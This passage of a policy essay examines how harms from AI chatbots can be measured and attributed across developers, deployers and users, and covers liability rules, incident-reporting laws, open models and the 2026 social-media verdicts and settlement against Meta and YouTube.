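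In the largest of these experiments, which involved 3,534 British adults, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it either friendlier and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In the main trial, 2,028 people were assigned to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Those with the relationship-seeking versions became more attached, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people with the colder versions.

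Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less. They associate this pattern with dependency, though it doesn't establish that a person is dependent. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional conversations, there was one additional person for every 11.

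People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Even a small average change can noticeably increase the number of people with severe problems. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the lowest-scoring 2.3% of people need treatment. If everyone's score fell by 0.06 standard deviations, the share needing treatment would rise to 2.6%, or about 34 more people in every 10,000. In this trial, however, the people who discussed emotional topics did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The gap arose because the people who discussed politics improved, so emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

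Chatbots can also help people, and a fair measurement has to include these benefits, which an incident database would not record. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, found gains in positive feelings such as calm, but no significant effect on depression, anxiety or anger.

All these experiments lasted weeks, while the typical user in the 185 case reports had been using chatbots for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. But only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but this can't fully replace the missing answers. The study also didn't assign participants to use the chatbot.

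Experiments of this size would also miss rare disasters. If a chatbot caused psychosis in 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users would most likely include no cases. Case reports are still the best way to discover such harms.

### Public-health methods for AI incidents

Two proposals from 2026 borrow methods that health agencies use when their case counts are incomplete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* would place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as rapid expansion or "endemic and mitigated". Analysts would first adjust the counts for reporting delays, how much the systems are used, and press attention. In the paper's data on self-driving cars, incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, and 57% of months had no incidents. The researchers concluded that statistical models could not determine the phase by themselves and that expert panels should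 decide.

Even the amount of use can be hard to measure. The paper's estimate of deepfake use is based on how many people had bookmarked popular deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone who bookmarks a program may never run it, and a single user can produce thousands of fakes.

Mengesha and colleagues applied their comparison of harm and use to US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's percentages with web traffic data to estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half, while total harm rose by two-thirds. The AI Incident Database had only twelve matching entries for 2025.

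The figure of 4 million is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots responded badly from OpenAI's results on especially difficult test conversations, and OpenAI says error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. The downward trend may still be right, but their model put its probability at only 59%, with a 32% chance that the data could not support any classification. They conclude that measuring a harm this private and widespread requires population surveys and data from the companies.

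### What better measurement would do to research

If monitoring consists of case reports, research will tend to focus on harms that make a clear and shocking story. A developer would rightly study why its chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, but it might never study whether the same chatbot makes 100 million people slightly lonelier, because nobody would file a report about that. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of measured tasks likewise predicts that effort will shift toward what is measured.

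OpenAI's choices partly fit this account. The company says it began with psychosis and mania partly because their symptoms are so intense. But it also added emotional reliance to its release tests, which can last for years without causing a dramatic incident. Measuring this harm across many users may have helped put it on the research agenda, although lawsuits and press coverage were also adding pressure to study it.

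Several kinds of study could detect widespread harms, and each needs different data.

| Study | What it could show | Data access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly giving users different versions of a model | Whether one version produces more signs of distress | Totals for each version, from the developer |
| A long trial with a group that does not use chatbots | Whether using a chatbot changes well-being | Volunteers' consent, surveys and records of their use |
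| Following users and non-users through medical records | Whether diagnoses or hospital admissions differ | Permission to link chatbot accounts to health records |
| Repeated surveys of the public | How common a harm is, and among whom | None from developers, though usage records would improve accuracy |

The largest developers have enough users to detect very small differences between versions. To detect a 5% increase in a sign that 0.15% of users show, a developer would need about 4.3 million people in each group, or roughly 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. An outside researcher could check the basic result using only the number of people who used each version and the number of them who showed the sign, and these totals wouldn't identify anyone.

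Comparing versions could still mislead researchers, because a kinder model might encourage more people to mention suicidal thoughts, raising the count even if the model were helping them. They would therefore need to survey some of the users or, with permission, check their medical records. Comparing versions also can't reveal a harm that every version causes equally, so some studies need a group that doesn't use chatbots.

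Governments could ask companies for some of this data. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with figures such as the number of users and what people use AI for, including therapy and medical questions. They expect companies to object that these figures would help competitors. They also recommend asking users to donate their conversations, or analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy. Data is harder to collect when people run openly published models on their own computers, because no company holds the records.

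Measuring these harms before release would also take longer. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like such a model later. To detect this drop before launch, it would have to run a trial for several weeks, and a company that releases several models a year may be reluctant to wait.

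## Harms with many contributing actors

Even when researchers can show that AI has made a harm more common, several companies may have contributed to it. In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot that a software company built on another company's AI model. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot says yes and gives a dose that would be fine for most adults, but the combination of drugs causes bleeding that puts her in hospital.

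The model would normally have added a warning about blood thinners, but the software company had configured it to keep its answers short. The pharmacy had the user's warfarin prescription on file but had not connected its files to the chatbot. The user didn't think to mention the warfarin.

| Actor | What it could have done | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask about other medicines, however short its answers | At most the conversation, which looks harmless |
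| Software company | Test whether short answers lose important warnings | Its own instructions and the conversation |
| Pharmacy chain | Connect the prescription files, or pass such questions to a pharmacist | The prescription, and a complaint if she makes one |
| Customer | Mention the warfarin | The bleeding, but perhaps not its connection to the answer |

The hospital sees the bleeding too, but may never learn about the chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single actor can see every sign of harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies in a supply chain tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that a risk can come from how their technologies interact. Here, the model and the instruction to be brief might each have passed if tested separately.

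It isn't obvious how to record such a harm either. If ten pharmacies use the same software and each has one case, a database could list ten incidents or one. Researchers might read ten entries as ten careless pharmacies, while a single entry would point them to the shared software. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to ask whether each person's actions helped to cause the result, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely, rather than blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation.

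All three companies in the pharmacy example could plead ignorance. Monitoring would weaken that excuse, because a company that has received reports of similar cases can no longer claim that it didn't know.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument in the context of machine learning.

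Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended this work to algorithmic supply chains in 2023. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is in the chain or what they are doing. Outsiders often can't see much further. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which. Someone investigating the pharmacy's chatbot might therefore have trouble finding out whose model it used.

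### Why sharing a loss can stop research

Even if everyone knew who had contributed, the contributors might still do too little research. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmstrom studied people who share what they jointly produce when nobody can observe how hard each one works. Each person bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it adds. Holmstrom showed that if the team divides everything it produces among its members, there is generally no way of dividing it that leads them all to work as hard as would be best for the team.

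The same problem arises with losses. Suppose research that costs a model developer $40 million would prevent $100 million of harm, which the developer and three other companies would otherwise share equally. The research would save the four companies $60 million more than it costs. But it would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer doesn't do it.

More accurate records of the total harm won't usually help. If the recorded total were corrected from $100 million to $140 million, the developer's share would be $35 million, which is still less than the $40 million cost of the research. The total would have to exceed $160 million to change the decision. Changing who bears the loss has a much larger effect. If only two companies shared the $100 million loss, each would save $50 million by preventing it, and the research would be worth doing.

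The four companies could also agree to pay $10 million each. But if three of them would fund the research anyway, at about $13 million each, the fourth can save its $25 million without paying anything. Four companies with contracts between them may be able to prevent this, but thousands of businesses using the same model probably can't.

### Four ways to change the incentive

The table applies four remedies to the same research.

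| Rule | What the research saves the developer | Does the research happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies share the loss equally | $25m | No |
| Each of the four pays the whole loss | $100m | Yes |
| Competing developers pay by market share, and this one has 60% and fixes only its own model | $36m | No |
| The developer alone pays the whole loss | $100m | Yes |
| Four companies share the loss, and a levy takes $10m from each for research | $25m, for a payment of $10m | Yes |

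#### Full liability for each contributor

If each company had to pay the full $100 million, any one of them would have enough reason to fund the research. Holmstrom proposed a similar group penalty for teams, which totals more than the team has lost. The four companies would pay $400 million for $100 million of harm, so the state or another outsider would have to keep the extra $300 million.

Ordinary law doesn't go that far. Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, but only once, and that company can often recover part of it from the others. Its expected cost may therefore fall back towards $25 million.

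The main objection to full liability is that minor contributors would leave the market. A software company that earns $2 million a year from the pharmacy chatbot won't risk $100 million in liability. The polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers for the same reason. If the company stays, it may have too little money for the threat of liability to affect its decisions.

#### Liability by market share

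Sometimes nobody can tell whose product caused an injury. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and many daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed the daughters to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each maker would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the mother took.

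A similar rule could apply if several developers' chatbots made people slightly lonelier and most users had tried more than one. The rule would divide the loss among competing developers, but not between a developer and a pharmacy that uses its model.

The main objection is that a careful company would still pay for its rivals' harm. Suppose a developer with 60% of the market pays for 60% of the total harm, and the $40 million of research would fix only its own model. Without the research, the total harm is $100 million and the developer pays $60 million. With the research, the total falls to $40 million and the developer pays $24 million. The research prevents $60 million of harm but saves the developer only $36 million, which is less than the research costs, so the developer does better to skip it.

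This mattered less for DES because the companies all used the same formula, so no company's pills were safer than another's. AI models do differ in safety, but if researchers measured how often each model caused the harm, a court could adjust each developer's share of liability to match. A careful developer would then keep the full benefit of its research.

#### A duty on whoever can best prevent the harm

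Lawmakers could instead place the whole loss on the developer, or order it to do the research. But choosing the right company is difficult. If they chose the pharmacy, which can't retrain the model and might need $120 million to achieve the same result, it would be cheaper for the pharmacy to pay for the harm. The right choice also depends on the harm. Connecting the prescription files might cost the pharmacy $1 million and prevent the bleeding without any research.

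*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Using these criteria to set damages could bring back the original problem, even though the division seems fair. If the developer's share were 35%, it would pay $35 million and skip the research. The criteria would work better for deciding which company has to take which precaution.

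#### A levy or public funds

A compulsory levy of $10 million on each company would pay for the research and stop any of them from leaving the cost to the others. Taxes could do the same, as they did for wind-shear research. The UK's Alignment Project already pools money, though contributions are voluntary.

The people who run such a fund have to choose good projects, usually without access to the developers' models or logs. A flat levy also gives a company no reason to use the results, since it pays the same $10 million however much harm its product does.

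Of the four remedies, a levy or public fund depends least on attribution. To choose research topics, its managers would mainly need to know which harms were common or growing, not which company caused each case. Even an anonymised summary like the one California plans could help them, although it would put little pressure on any particular developer.

### How reporting rules treat causation

A law that requires incident reports has to specify how strong the connection between a system and a harm must be. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report once it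 suspects a causal link.

These thresholds are low because the system doesn't have to be the only cause, and the provider doesn't need the proof a court would require before awarding damages. The Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first, and then the authorities. If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk, this could bring the prescription and the conversation together.

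The test suits individual cases much better than widespread ones. If a chatbot raised the risk of depression by 5%, its provider could reasonably say that no particular case was likely to be its fault, and report none of them.

The questions on the form also affect what researchers can learn. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form first asks for the likely cause and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD's voluntary framework asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether several systems interacted. Answers to the OECD's questions would be more useful in a case like the pharmacy's.

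The California and New York laws place their main reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models. The software company and the pharmacy would have no duty under either law, although they made two of the companies' three mistakes.

### Open models and agents

Openly released models make this harder, because people can run them without the developer seeing the results. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs of the attack, and each victim would see only its own infected machines.

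People who adapt open models often have few duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most modifications use far less.

An AI agent may have no single developer. One company may supply the model, another may write the tools the agent uses, and a third may give it instructions and access to accounts. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. About half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments.

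Matias and Zhang recommend judging an agent's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than by the amount of computing used to train its model. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment chain and to be less of a burden on those who file reports. This should produce better records, but someone would still have to pay for research on the problems recorded. The case for public or pooled money seems strongest for open models, because their developers can't recall a faulty version and receive less information and less pressure than developers who host their own models.

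### The social-media verdict against Meta and Google

Social media lawsuits test whether courts can attribute a widespread harm to particular companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. She said they had addicted her and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

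The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta had argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, but the jury did not have to decide that the apps were the only cause. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that she saw substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of the content on it.

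Each company designed and ran its own app, so the jury could examine features such as endless scrolling without working through a chain of suppliers. The jury divided responsibility between two companies that had done similar things to the same person. Dividing responsibility between a model developer, a software company and a pharmacy would be harder, because each would control only part of the product.

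The award matters mainly because more than 3,300 similar lawsuits were pending in California's state courts. If every one led to a $6 million award, the total would be about $20 billion. Many may fail or settle for less, but the possibility of such a large total gives the companies a strong reason to act. A lawsuit uncovered this evidence, so the case is a better guide to the effect of attribution than to the effect of incident monitoring.

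#### Appeals and settlements

Meta and YouTube both appealed the jury verdict in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither appeal appears to have been decided by November. In late October, Meta settled with two more teenagers whose case was about to go to trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

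Organisations harmed less directly have had mixed results from lawsuits. A Kentucky school district was due to receive $27 million in settlements, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*. But Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* that a California appeals court refused in November to revive four other districts' claims of negligence and nuisance.

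The largest consequence so far came from a separate case, which Meta settled in August with nearly every US state for up to about $18 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps by default and to block their access at night.

The settlement also tries to address the fact that several companies contribute to the harm. Meta says that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. About $5 billion of the payment therefore depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar limits and making their own payments. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) names YouTube and TikTok as the rivals, while Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) also includes Snap. If the rivals agree, Meta's limit falls to one hour, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement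 in child safety trial* (2026). This reduces the competitive disadvantage of acting first, but the stricter limit depends on companies that did not sign the agreement.

#### The research response

As part of the settlement, Meta said it would establish an independent foundation for social-media research and share data from consenting users, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. The foundation could help outsiders study which features harm teenagers, although users who consent may differ from those who refuse. Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy, which will probably require some technical research.

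An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, rival companies and outside researchers would learn little from them.

The states can spend their money on after-school programmes and youth mental health, among other things. Most of the changes Meta lists apply to products that teenagers already use. None requires the company to study how a new feature affects teenagers before launching it.
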